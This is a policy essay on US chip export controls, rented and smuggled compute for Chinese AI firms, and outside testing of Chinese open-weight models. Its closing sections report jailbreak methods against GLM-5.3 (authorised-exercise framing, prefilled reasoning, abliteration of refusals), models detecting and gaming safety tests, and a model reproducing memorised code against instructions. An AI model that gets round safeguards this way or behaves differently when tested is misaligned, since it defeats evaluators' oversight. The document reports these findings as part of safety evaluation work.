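Domestic production determines how much compute Chinese firms have once their other sources are closed off. With access through American cloud firms, they would have 20% as much compute as the United States in 2030 if domestic production grows slowly and 33% if it grows fast. With strict enforcement, they would have 6% or 20%. If the American total is about the same in each case, fast domestic growth adds 13 or 14 percentage points under either policy. That increases Chinese compute by about two-thirds with cloud access, but more than triples it under strict enforcement because Chinese firms have so little from other sources.

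Losing rented and smuggled chips would explain most of the rise to 12 in 2027. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* quotes an estimate by the think tank Institute for Progress that rented chips supply nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggled chips another fifth. Losing both entirely would raise a ratio of 6 to nearly 11, close to Rhodium's 12. This is only a rough check, since smuggled chips already in China would stay there.

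Rhodium's fast-growth scenario may be too optimistic about China. It implies domestic chips worth about 14% of the American installed base. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, Huawei's 2030 output equals 12% to 18% of Nvidia's 2028 output. The first figure measures installed chips and the second a year's production, so they aren't directly comparable, but both require Chinese memory makers to expand very quickly. Rhodium itself thinks a muddled policy between its two scenarios is most likely.

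The bank UBS expects Chinese companies to supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025, according to Hindustan Times. Such forecasts of market share can be misleading, because China could reach that share and still have less compute than it would have had with imports. Tencent, for example, is considering moving up to half of its planned 30 billion yuan of Nvidia spending to Chinese suppliers, but Freedom Bunker reports that its total spending in 2027 is likely to fall because those suppliers can't meet demand.

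### Did the controls cause self-reliance?

Opponents argue that the controls are creating the Chinese competitor the United States fears. The Washington think tank ITIF (2025) wrote that blocking Nvidia's sales speeds up China's efforts to build a self-sufficient chip industry. James similarly notes that SMIC gained a captive market for AI chips when sanctions kept foreign competitors out.

Supporters reply that Beijing had already chosen this course. DW traces the goal to the Made in China 2025 plan, which came years before the October 2022 controls, but it also says the restrictions pushed Beijing to speed up. Epoch AI concludes that the controls have made it far harder, slower and more expensive for Huawei to compete.

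The two sides are partly describing different policies. A ban on selling chips to China gives Chinese chipmakers more customers, while a ban on selling chipmaking equipment to those companies limits how much they can produce. Which effect is larger depends on whether Chinese output has been limited more by a lack of demand or a lack of equipment.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that equipment limits China's chip output more than demand does. SMIC's factories are nearly full, designers compete for its advanced lines, and it is raising prices, so an extra order mostly raises the price or displaces another customer. The order can still increase output later, because SMIC can invest its higher profits, but only if it can buy or develop the machines. Chinese companies have eagerly bought foreign machines where they are still available. Export rules don't cover most of the tools for bonding one die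 on top of another, and China's share of sales at Besi, a leading supplier of these tools, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. Huawei plans to stack dies in its Ascend chips from 2030 to get around its lack of EUV lithography machines.

Older types of chip are another useful comparison because the controls affected them much less. Chinese capacity in these chips grew four times faster than global demand between 2014 and 2025, according to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. The expansion began long before the controls, which suggests that Chinese policy could drive it without them. But CSIS also reports that buyers are switching to Chinese suppliers partly as insurance against future controls, so the American controls probably contributed to the expansion.

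Beijing's refusal of most H200s supports the view that China would now pursue self-reliance even if it could buy American chips. The refusal leaves open how the policy began, because Beijing may have learned from four years of controls not to rely on American suppliers.

A better test will come in 2027 and 2028. If SMIC and CXMT make substantially more advanced chips and memory than they had planned before the rental restrictions of November 2026, the restrictions will probably have accelerated Chinese production. If output stays close to plan while prices and domestic market share rise, the restrictions will mainly have reduced China's total supply. Researchers would have to allow for the AI boom, which would have increased investment anyway. For now, it seems most likely that the chip bans strengthened China's existing drive to make its own chips, but that the equipment bans slowed this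 effort more than the chip bans helped it.

### What a delay is worth

A bloc with less compute can still reach a given capability later, because better algorithms reduce the compute it needs. As a simple model, suppose a follower has to close a fixed gap in compute, and algorithmic progress and new chips together multiply its effective compute by the same factor every year. Then

delay in years = ln(compute ratio) ÷ ln(yearly factor)

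If algorithmic progress is a factor of 3 a year, the slowest rate in the range that Barnett cites, and no new chips are added, a ratio of 6 gives a delay of about 20 months and a ratio of 12 gives about 27. If the yearly factor is 10, the delays are 9 and 13 months. Strict enforcement that doubles the ratio therefore adds between about four and eight months in these examples, much less than a doubling of the delay. The ChinaTalk article makes the same point about the leader. Each step in capability takes multiplicatively more compute, so American labs could give up a large share of their compute and lose less ground than people expect.

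The model roughly fits the evidence. A ratio of 7 and ChinaTalk's delay of 13 to 14 months without American help imply a yearly factor of between 5 and 6. But the model leaves out two things that would have opposite effects on the gap. China could concentrate its chips on one project, so the largest Chinese training run might be closer to the largest American one than the national totals are. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that as AI systems take over more research, the side with more compute can run more of them and increase its lead.

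A one-year delay means that dangerous capabilities should appear first in American models, which gives officials and companies time to test those models, fix the software weaknesses they find and write rules before Chinese models have the same capabilities. A model that can break into 2026 computer systems is less dangerous in 2027 if people have fixed those systems by then. The delay helps much less against dangers that can't be fixed this way, and a model a year behind may still be capable enough to cause serious harm.

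The delay could also let American authorities slow their own developers without losing the lead. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Without an answer, the authorities may always find a reason to wait for a larger lead.

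## Smuggled chips, rented compute and third countries

How far Chinese developers fall behind depends on how much American compute they can still get after Washington closes one source. A company that can't legally buy an American chip may rent one abroad, buy a smuggled one or make do with a Chinese one. This displacement in hardware may make the activity easier or harder for the authorities to see.

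Trade patterns suggest that displacement has been large. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of the most advanced US AI chips as the United States tightened its chip controls on China, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Some of those chips would have gone there anyway. Tan's *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, notes that US cloud companies were investing more than $21 billion in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand.

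The H20 restrictions of 2025 are a cleaner test. While the US blocked H20 sales to China between April and July, smugglers moved over $1 billion of other AI chips into the country, according to Financial Times reporting that Epoch AI cites. After the US lifted the block, demand for smuggled chips appeared to fall. China then restricted H20 imports itself, so it is unclear whether the fall lasted.

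### Five channels compared

Chinese developers have five main sources of compute, and American authorities can see and stop different things in each.

| Channel | What US authorities can see | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed sale to China | The buyer, the number of chips and the remote users it declares | The next shipment, but not chips already delivered |
| Rental inside the United States | Potentially a great deal, through the cloud company | Little under export law, because no chip leaves the country |
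| Rental in a third country | Customer records, if the data centre hands them over | New chips for the data centre and, since November 2026, large rentals |
| Smuggled chips | Whatever investigators uncover | Shipments and sellers outside China |
| Chinese-made chips | Large sites, by satellite, and rough production totals | Foreign tools, memory and parts |

Washington's leverage depends mostly on who has the chips. It can't switch off an H200 in a Shenzhen data centre, but a cloud company can end a rental the same day. The threat of losing access lasts as long as the contract, and Tan reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's capacity for five to seven years.

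American officials can see the most about computing power rented inside the United States, where export law gives the government the least control. A licensed sale produces a lot of paperwork beforehand, but after delivery the Chinese buyer is responsible for screening its own remote users, and American officials cannot directly see what it trains.

### How much smuggling there is

Under the Trump administration, American prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations into the smuggling of chips worth billions of dollars, according to a joint statement by the Commerce Department and the Department of Justice (2026). The largest case concerns about $2.5 billion of servers from the American company Supermicro, sold to a firm in Southeast Asia. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* reports that the indictment traces $510 million of the servers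 to China. Epoch AI reads other passages in the indictment as implying that at least half of the $2.5 billion total went there.

These are allegations, and defendants have admitted to much smaller amounts. A plea deal in the Hao Global case covers 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China.

Epoch AI added up the chips reported as diverted or missing in indictments and press investigations, and reached a total of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The allegations involving Supermicro and Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, account for almost nine-tenths of the chips in the cases it lists, so the total would be badly wrong if either allegation were.

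To include undetected smuggling in its estimate, Epoch AI has to guess what share of smuggling is detected. Its central guess, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, is about a quarter, with a range of 10% to 80%. That gives a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents. A separate calculation, based on the number of sellers inside China and the size of their deals, gives about 700,000. Combining the two gives a median of 660,000, roughly a third of China's total compute.

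The two calculations agree fairly well, but they share some sources. The similarity to older estimates is not independent confirmation either, because Epoch AI modelled the Chinese sellers largely on the method used by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025). For 2024, CNAS estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled, and Epoch AI estimated 169,000.

Customs data are more useful as a check because they don't depend on smugglers getting caught. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Two countries' trade figures often differ for innocent reasons, but a sixfold difference is hard to explain that way.

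A newer estimate is much higher. The research firm SemiAnalysis says that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware has reached China. Tom's Hardware points out that it doesn't explain how it turned chips into gigawatts, and the choice matters a great deal:

- If the figure counts only the chips' own rated power, it could mean 1.5 million of Nvidia's B200s. They would supply about 3.4 million H100-equivalents, more than ChinaTalk's central estimate of 2.8 million for all the compute available to China.
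- If it counts whole servers, at the 1.3 kilowatts or so that each H100 needs in an eight-chip system, it means about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, which is within Epoch AI's range.

The lower reading seems more likely, although SemiAnalysis's figure covers most of another year of smuggling. Several hundred thousand H100-equivalents is a reasonable minimum, and more than a million is quite possible. None of these estimates shows how many of the chips are in one place, which matters more than the national total to a supervisor worried about a secret training run.

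### Megaspeed and the delay in using leverage

Megaspeed was an official Nvidia partner. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs from 2023 to November 2025, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 when it checked Megaspeed's sites, according to press reports that Epoch AI quotes. Epoch AI counts the other 50,000 as missing and allows for the possibility that none went to China. Megaspeed says it complies with US export controls.

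The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of its sales to the company. In June its agents inspected Megaspeed together with Singaporean officials and interviewed its chief executive, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. This is how supervision through a shared supply chain is supposed to work, since American officials could get records from the supplier and the supplier could stop selling.

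The government was much slower to use its own powers. The Commerce Department added Megaspeed to the Entity List, its trade blacklist, on 23 November 2026, about 17 months after the inspection. By then a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive had put Megaspeed in the news, and the Treasury secretary had complained on television that it was still not on the list. *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that the department had made no additions since October 2025. The administration had held off listing more than 100 other companies that officials considered security risks, because it did not want to raise tensions with Beijing.

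Megaspeed had known about the investigation since the inspection at the latest, so the wish to avoid alerting a suspect, which can be a good reason to delay a listing, doesn't explain much here. Nvidia's decision to stop selling to the company limited the damage but did not bind other suppliers.

The listing's effect is disputed. Chris McGuire, a former White House official who worked on export controls, argued that it would have essentially no effect on Megaspeed's access to Nvidia chips. The department had left out a designation that extends a listing to foreign-made goods, and TSMC makes most of the chips in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* replies that a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made, and that the listing creates a presumption that officials will refuse a licence. The reply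 is convincing for advanced chips, but less powerful ones may still get through.

The American government therefore had visibility into Megaspeed and leverage over it for well over a year, but for most of that time it did not use the leverage. A shared supply chain gives a government the means to supervise, but officials may not use them if they have other priorities.

### Whether to let Chinese developers rent

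According to Tan's study, published in May 2026, Chinese companies could at the time legally rent restricted chips, even in data centres inside the United States. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was using about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Tencent had signed a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud company for access to 15,000 B200s. The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026) adds that a White House adviser accused Moonshot of using high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand.

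Supporters of restrictions argue that it makes no sense to ban the sale of a chip but allow its use over a network, since a company can train a frontier model on chips located elsewhere. They also argue that ending these rentals would make Chinese companies value licensed chips more, giving Washington more bargaining power.

The main argument for allowing rentals is that they might let US intelligence agencies learn how capable Chinese developers' models are becoming. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect information from American cloud companies about foreigners abroad. These companies generally say they don't monitor what customers run, but they are technically able to. Tan leaves open how valuable the information would be, and nothing in the study shows that the agencies have obtained any.

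Restrictions also use up leverage. Tan argues that the United States can make this threat only once, and that carrying it out early would push China to make more of its own chips. China could also retaliate, as it did in 2025 when it restricted rare earth exports after the United States extended its controls to the subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies.

Chinese companies seem to prefer renting compute in third countries to renting it in the United States. Tan thinks the most likely reason is that they know the US government can collect more intelligence within its own borders. This is plausible, but Tan cites no evidence of what the companies were thinking. Price, available capacity and fear of a sudden American ban could also explain the choice. The preference itself is uncertain, because Tan acknowledges having much less information about Chinese rentals inside the United States.

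If Tan's explanation is right, Chinese developers choose data centres in third countries because American agencies see less there. That would weaken the intelligence argument for not restricting those rentals. The argument would still apply to rentals from American companies, especially in the United States.

Tan also reports an argument that individual rentals are too small to matter. According to this argument, INF Tech's 2,300 chips are enough to adjust a frontier model but "orders of magnitude" too few to train a new one. If they are B200s, however, they supply as much compute as about 5,200 H100s. At 40% utilisation, that would be 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. This is well short of the frontier in 2026, but it is not negligible, even though INF Tech is a small start-up, and Tencent's contract is more than six times as large.

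### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026, the US government released a rule that restricts these rentals, and it took effect three days later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) makes three changes that affect rented and diverted chips.

A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that it knows will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The limit covers companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo. It also applies to chips already abroad. An operator that starts serving such customers above the limit needs its own licence, and those that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one.

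The rule also requires chip sellers to check their customers' customers by obtaining the data centre's screening records, including who owns its clients. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the law presumes that the seller knows about the forbidden use unless the seller can resolve the doubt.

Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the chips are for, because American officials consider diversion more likely there. Shipments to companies with American parents are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. According to the National Law Review (2026), these reports must list the parties, their parent companies, the destination, the product, the quantity and the date.

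The 12 million limit is low. For 16-bit numbers, it works out at:

12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10^17

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the limit. At 40% utilisation they perform 3 × 10^17 operations per second, or about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. That is about a sixteenth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 and less than a quarter of the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which the chips would need more than a year to reach. For the newer B200, the limit is 334 chips, and Tencent's Japanese contract is 45 times that.

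Tan had suggested focusing licence reviews on clusters big enough to train frontier models. The bureau chose a far lower limit, which also covers a lot of inference. A few dozen chips can run one copy of a frontier model, so when a Chinese company serves customers in Southeast Asia from local data centres, its cloud provider could need a licence even if the company trains nothing there.

A low limit makes small sites visible. About 760 H100s draw roughly one megawatt, a tenth of the power at which satellites can reliably detect a site. Customer records can reveal a rental that satellites would miss.

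The rule doesn't cover chips in American data centres, because they have not been exported. It also exempts systems used only to recommend products or content, such as a shopping site's suggestions, as long as someone reports the arrangement. To confirm that the chips do nothing else, someone would need to know what the customer runs, and cloud companies generally say they don't monitor that.

Its legal basis is also uncertain. The bureau advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not subject to export rules, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The Remote Access Security Act would give the bureau explicit authority over remote access, including access to chips inside the United States. The House of Representatives passed an earlier version in 2024, which stalled in the Senate,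 and has since passed a revised version that has not become law. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority. A cloud company challenging the rule could cite that support against the bureau.

The bureau now also says that a rule from 2023 already required a licence if a Chinese company was going to use most of a foreign data centre's computing power. It encourages companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Washington could learn a lot about past rentals from these reports, but a company that believed it was acting legally may prefer to challenge the bureau's interpretation, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls contestable.

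Enforcement will be hard too. According to Tan, government auditors have found that hardware controls alone strain the bureau's resources. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the announcement. WilmerHale takes this as a sign of disagreement within the government, so the department responsible for enforcing the rule may not have wanted it.

### More visible, or out of sight?

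Whether the rule leaves more Chinese AI development unseen depends on how much Washington could see before and where the renters go. Suppose a restriction closes a channel completely, and some share of the activity moves to a channel that is harder to see. The amount of unseen activity rises only if

share that moves > (1 − share visible before) ÷ (1 − share visible afterwards)

The following figures are invented. Suppose Washington could see 80% of the activity in American data centres and 10% of the activity in the channels that replaced them. A ban on renting in the United States would increase unseen activity if more than 22% of the rented activity moved to those channels. The rest would stop, because smuggled and Chinese chips are scarce or expensive. If Washington could see only 30% of third-country rentals, a ban on those would increase unseen activity if more than 78% moved.

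Before November 2026, American rules did not generally require foreign data centres to tell Washington who their Chinese customers were. The government would therefore have lost relatively little information by restricting these rentals, unless its intelligence agencies knew much more than the public record suggests. It would lose more by closing American data centres to Chinese developers. Tan supports closing both channels together, because restricting only foreign rentals would send Chinese companies to American data centres. That would be one of the better outcomes for supervision, since the customers would be within easier reach of American courts and intelligence agencies, but a bad one for anyone whose main aim is to limit Chinese capability.

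Some renters may instead spread their work across several data centres. The bureau adds together data centres that are linked and share work, even if their only connection is digital. But if a developer rented from 14 unrelated companies, each could stay just below the limit while together they supplied as much compute as 10,000 H100s. Training one model across the sites might make them "linked" in the legal sense, but each operator would see only its own customer. Tan warns that dividing work between clusters could hide the total. Slow connections between distant sites would make this awkward for a large training run, though much less so for inference.

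Operators have an incentive to stay ignorant of such arrangements, so the presumption against sellers who can't get customer records matters. A data centre that wants to keep buying Nvidia chips has to ask for those records, but one that doesn't plan to buy more has less reason to, even though the rule still applies to the chips it owns.

So far there are more signs of lost capability than of hidden activity. Zhipu's next flagship may be late and Tencent expects its training to slow, which would be unlikely if both had found easy replacements. But hidden activity is harder to report on, and the deadline for existing rentals is more than two months away.

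Washington could have monitored Chinese use of rented compute without blocking it, by requiring cloud companies to report large Chinese customers but not requiring permission to serve them. ChinaTalk argues that the government needs customer checks to know how China uses compute, even if it doesn't want to obstruct that use. Developers would have less reason to go elsewhere if their use were only monitored. However, they would keep the compute, and customer records would still not show what a model could do.

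### Compute havens

A compute haven is a country that lets AI developers use large amounts of compute without supervising what they do with it. A developer could move its training there to avoid rules at home.

The main argument against worrying about havens is that they would need chips made in other countries. Under Belfield's proposed import system, a country trying to become a haven would fail certification, and the chip-producing states would not supply it. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three manufacturers worldwide, compared with between 6 and 59 for each item restricted under nuclear technology controls.

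Concentration helps because the steps depend on each other, so a refusal at any one of them can be enough. This assumes that the producing states will refuse, and their record is mixed. For years the bureau could have attached remote-access conditions to its chip licences, but Tan notes that it generally did not. Meanwhile, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to foreign data centres that Chinese AI companies used, according to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips*. American suppliers had equipped data centres that were already something like a haven from American supervision.

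The November rule is meant to change this. The bureau says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. Malaysia or Thailand would find such threats hard to ignore as long as Nvidia has no serious competitor.

When there is only one chip supply chain, a haven needs every essential supplier to agree, but if a rival bloc had a complete chain of its own, the agreement of either bloc's suppliers would be enough. A country that lost access to Nvidia could turn to Huawei, and each bloc might relax its conditions for fear of losing the customer to the other. Tan worries about a milder version of this, in which the cost of screening customers leads foreign data centres to choose Chinese chips.

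China can't supply many havens yet. Huawei's output this year is less than 4% of Nvidia's in computing power, and Tan describes a severe shortage of Chinese chips for export. But one haven would not need many chips. At half an H100 each, 20,000 Ascends would match the 10,000-chip cluster in the earlier training example. That is less than 1.5% of the number Huawei is likely to make in 2026. Beijing would have to divert those chips from Chinese developers who want them, which gives it a reason to refuse that is unrelated to safety, though this reason will weaken as Chinese production grows.

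A haven with Chinese chips could still be subject to some supervision. Beijing could attach conditions to its sales, as Washington does, and would have the same reasons to fear an uncontrolled model on someone else's territory. Belfield's argument can still hold with a second supplier if both blocs refuse to sell to countries that don't regulate frontier developers. Each bloc would then have to trust, or be able to check, that the other was also refusing.

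## What released and restricted models reveal to outsiders

Beijing can keep foreign inspectors out of its data centres. But when a Chinese developer publishes a model's weights, any foreign agency with enough chips can test the model without asking permission. Outsiders can therefore learn a good deal about what a bloc's models can do even if they know little about how the bloc made them.

### Weights, paid access and papers

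An agency that has downloaded the weights can count the parameters, read the model's reasoning, repeat a test on an identical copy, and train away the model's safeguards to see what it does without them. The developer can't watch the tests or change the model halfway through. With paid access, the agency sends questions to the developer's servers, and the developer can log them, hide the model's reasoning or close the account. But paid access shows what customers get, including any filters that are not part of the weights.

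For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI, the US government's testing centre, downloaded the model's weights from Hugging Face and ran the model on its own servers. The model comes from Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai outside China. CAISI first checked its set-up by reproducing two of Zhipu's published scores. It warns that Zhipu's paid service, which it did not use, might give different results, especially on safeguards.

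Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, but the weights were not due until 27 July, so testers at first had less access to the model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on 23 July, covers only selected tests, a limit the two agencies attribute to how the model was hosted. The assessment's overall cyber score rests on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. AISI, the British institute, planned to run its usual tests once it had the weights.

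Technical papers can describe methods that outsiders can't discover by testing a model. *GLM-5* (2026), for example, describes how Zhipu separated two parts of reinforcement learning, generating attempts and learning from them, to keep its GPUs busier. This helps anyone estimating how much compute a run used. But developers choose what to publish. Zhipu released no technical report specific to GLM-5.1, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists the training data specific to GLM-5.3 as undisclosed. The model card, *GLM-5.3*, discloses more about scoring, including that Zhipu replaced some of the anti-cheating checks on one benchmark because they could reject valid solutions.

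The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 releases by nine large Chinese companies and found specific safety results for only 31 of them, or 3.6%, according to the news site Arab48. Nine of those 31 releases had results available by launch. The study counts different sizes and versions of a model separately and doesn't apply a flagship's results to its smaller versions, so the figure for flagships alone could be higher. SemiAnalysis also cautions that it measured disclosure, and that companies may test models without publishing the results.

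### What outside tests have found

CAISI judged GLM-5.2's overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. In April CAISI had put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind the frontier. Zhipu made a stronger claim for GLM-5.2, placing its coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI checked this with a public test, SWE-Bench Verified, and with PortBench, a test it had written and kept private. The scores are percentages:

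| Model | SWE-Bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 89.6 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0 | 78.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1 | 60.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3 | 41.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6 | 43.8 |

GLM-5.2 trails GPT-5.5 by about 6 points on the public test and 36 on the private one. One likely reason for the difference is that developers' training data contain the public problems or similar ones. This is probably not the only reason, since the tests involve different tasks (fixing reported bugs and rewriting programs in another language) and Opus 4.8 also does much worse on PortBench. Zhipu's claim looks generous whatever the reasons.

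GLM-5.2's safeguards were uneven. The model refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious cyber requests but never refused any of ten tasks that involved building a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw).

Kimi K3 was better at cyberattacks than GLM-5.2 but well behind the best American models. On ExploitBench, which uses flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser, it scored 32% to GLM-5.2's 24%. GLM-5.2 scored 21% in CAISI's own report, so small differences on this test mean little. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, while the best American models did so on 20 of 41 tasks. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders.

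CAISI's most recent published assessment of a Chinese model, from 17 September, covers GLM-5.3. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that CAISI found it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, about four months behind the American frontier. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports that Epoch AI puts the gap at six to seven months.

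Two companies have also tested GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's tests. Kumari reports that on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Anthropic sells closed models and benefits if open ones look dangerous, but it says its findings broadly match CAISI's.

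Irregular, a company that tests AI models, gave GLM-5.3 a harder task, using the weights Zhipu had officially released. The model had to plan and carry out attacks with many dependent steps. It completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that leading closed models completed 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 scenarios in separate tests.

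GLM-5.3 seems close to American models from earlier in 2026 at building a single exploit, but further behind at sustaining a long attack. The British institute found a similar pattern in GLM-5.2, which was about four months behind on narrow tasks and seven in simulated networks. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the institute considers the seven-month figure less reliable because it comes from fewer scenarios.

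Open weights also let smaller countries test models themselves. On 30 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation of GLM-5.3's ability to write attack code. The institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable at this as the previous model, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026).

### What tests after release miss

A model can score well on a test by recalling code from its training, and a tester who checks only the answers would miss this. Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source code, and remembered code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular reviewed. In a separate test, the model repeatedly reproduced remembered code even though Irregular had explicitly forbidden it.

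Models may also behave differently if they detect that they are being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within months, Chinese models went from almost never detecting tests to detecting them nearly as often as American models. DeepSeek V4 Pro's reasoning included a remark that a scenario was probably fictional. Testers who have a model's weights can at least read such remarks.

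Testing also takes time. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, CAISI dated its assessment 8 July, and NIST (2026), its parent agency, published it on 17 July. The Kimi K3 assessment took only a week but covered far less. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, recommends that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of a major release. Judging by these two cases, an assessment that fast would have to be a rough first check. The department could use it to warn people to patch their systems, but could not recall weights that had already been released.

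Training compute is one thing outsiders can't learn from a released model. It is usually estimated as 6 × parameters × training tokens, and the weights give only the number of parameters. If a model uses 100 billion parameters for each token, training it on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU's threshold of 10^25. Training it on 30 trillion takes 1.8 × 10^25, above the threshold, but the weights would be the same size.

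Outsiders cannot test a model whose training run failed. They know about DeepSeek's trouble training R2 on Huawei chips from reporting, for example. They also cannot test a finished model that a company keeps for its own research. Testing a released model establishes only the minimum its developer could do on the day of release, and the developer may be months further along in private.

### If Chinese developers stopped publishing weights

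Without weights, foreign agencies could run only a narrower set of tests, and the developer could see what they asked the model, as with Kimi K3 in its first week. They could no longer retrain a model to find abilities that its safeguards hide. If Beijing also stopped foreigners from buying access, the agencies would have only papers, leaks and intelligence. Attackers abroad would lose access too, which would slow the spread of dangerous capabilities.

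Chinese developers have not stopped releasing model weights, but they show signs of more caution. In August Zhipu held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards because the model was so good at exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, says that some large commercial users must negotiate separate agreements under new licences, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to the most advanced models. But China's proposed export rules are lenient towards open-source technology, so the government seems to want the option of closing models but not to use it widely for now.

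### Gomes's argument about restriction

Anyone who has downloaded a model can run it where no provider or regulator sees it, or build it into a product under another name. The House committees found that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is hard to track.

Gomes argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting model weights could make AI use harder to supervise. If governments limit access to models without offering a supervised alternative, Gomes expects some people to use AI through informal channels, others to depend more on foreign clouds, and others to turn to providers outside Western regulation. A supervised alternative, such as a monitored cloud with subsidised prices, would keep more of the activity where auditors can check it.

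Gomes supports this with several pieces of evidence:

- American prosecutors broke up a network that smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025.
- In a 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner, 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools.
- By 2025 Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, and free software had made it easy to run small ones on ordinary computers.

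The evidence on chip restrictions and workplace bans shows that people evade restrictions on things they want, but the workplace bans often cover services whose providers can still see what users do. The growth of Hugging Face shows how many models are available, but there is no sign that restrictions caused it. None of this evidence measures how use changes when a government restricts model weights. Gomes offers a cautious conjecture about this, saying that such policies "may reduce visibility without proportionally reducing risk".

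Gomes's argument is also weaker for people who run downloaded models on their own computers than for people who would otherwise use a monitored service. Running a downloaded model is already unsupervised, so restricting new weights can't make it less visible. Restrictions could push people towards older or foreign weights, whose use is just as invisible but which might be less capable.

The case for restriction rests on how easily users can defeat an open-weight model's safeguards. Anthropic's researchers got GLM-5.3 to engage with a harmful cyber request 64% of the time by presenting it as an authorised security exercise, and 92% of the time by writing the start of the model's reasoning for it. After they altered the weights to weaken its refusals, a technique known as abliteration, it engaged every time. On two of three sets of harmful requests, abliteration cut the refusal rate from over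 90% to about 3% and 2%, with little loss of general scientific ability. Other developers published altered versions within days of the model's release.

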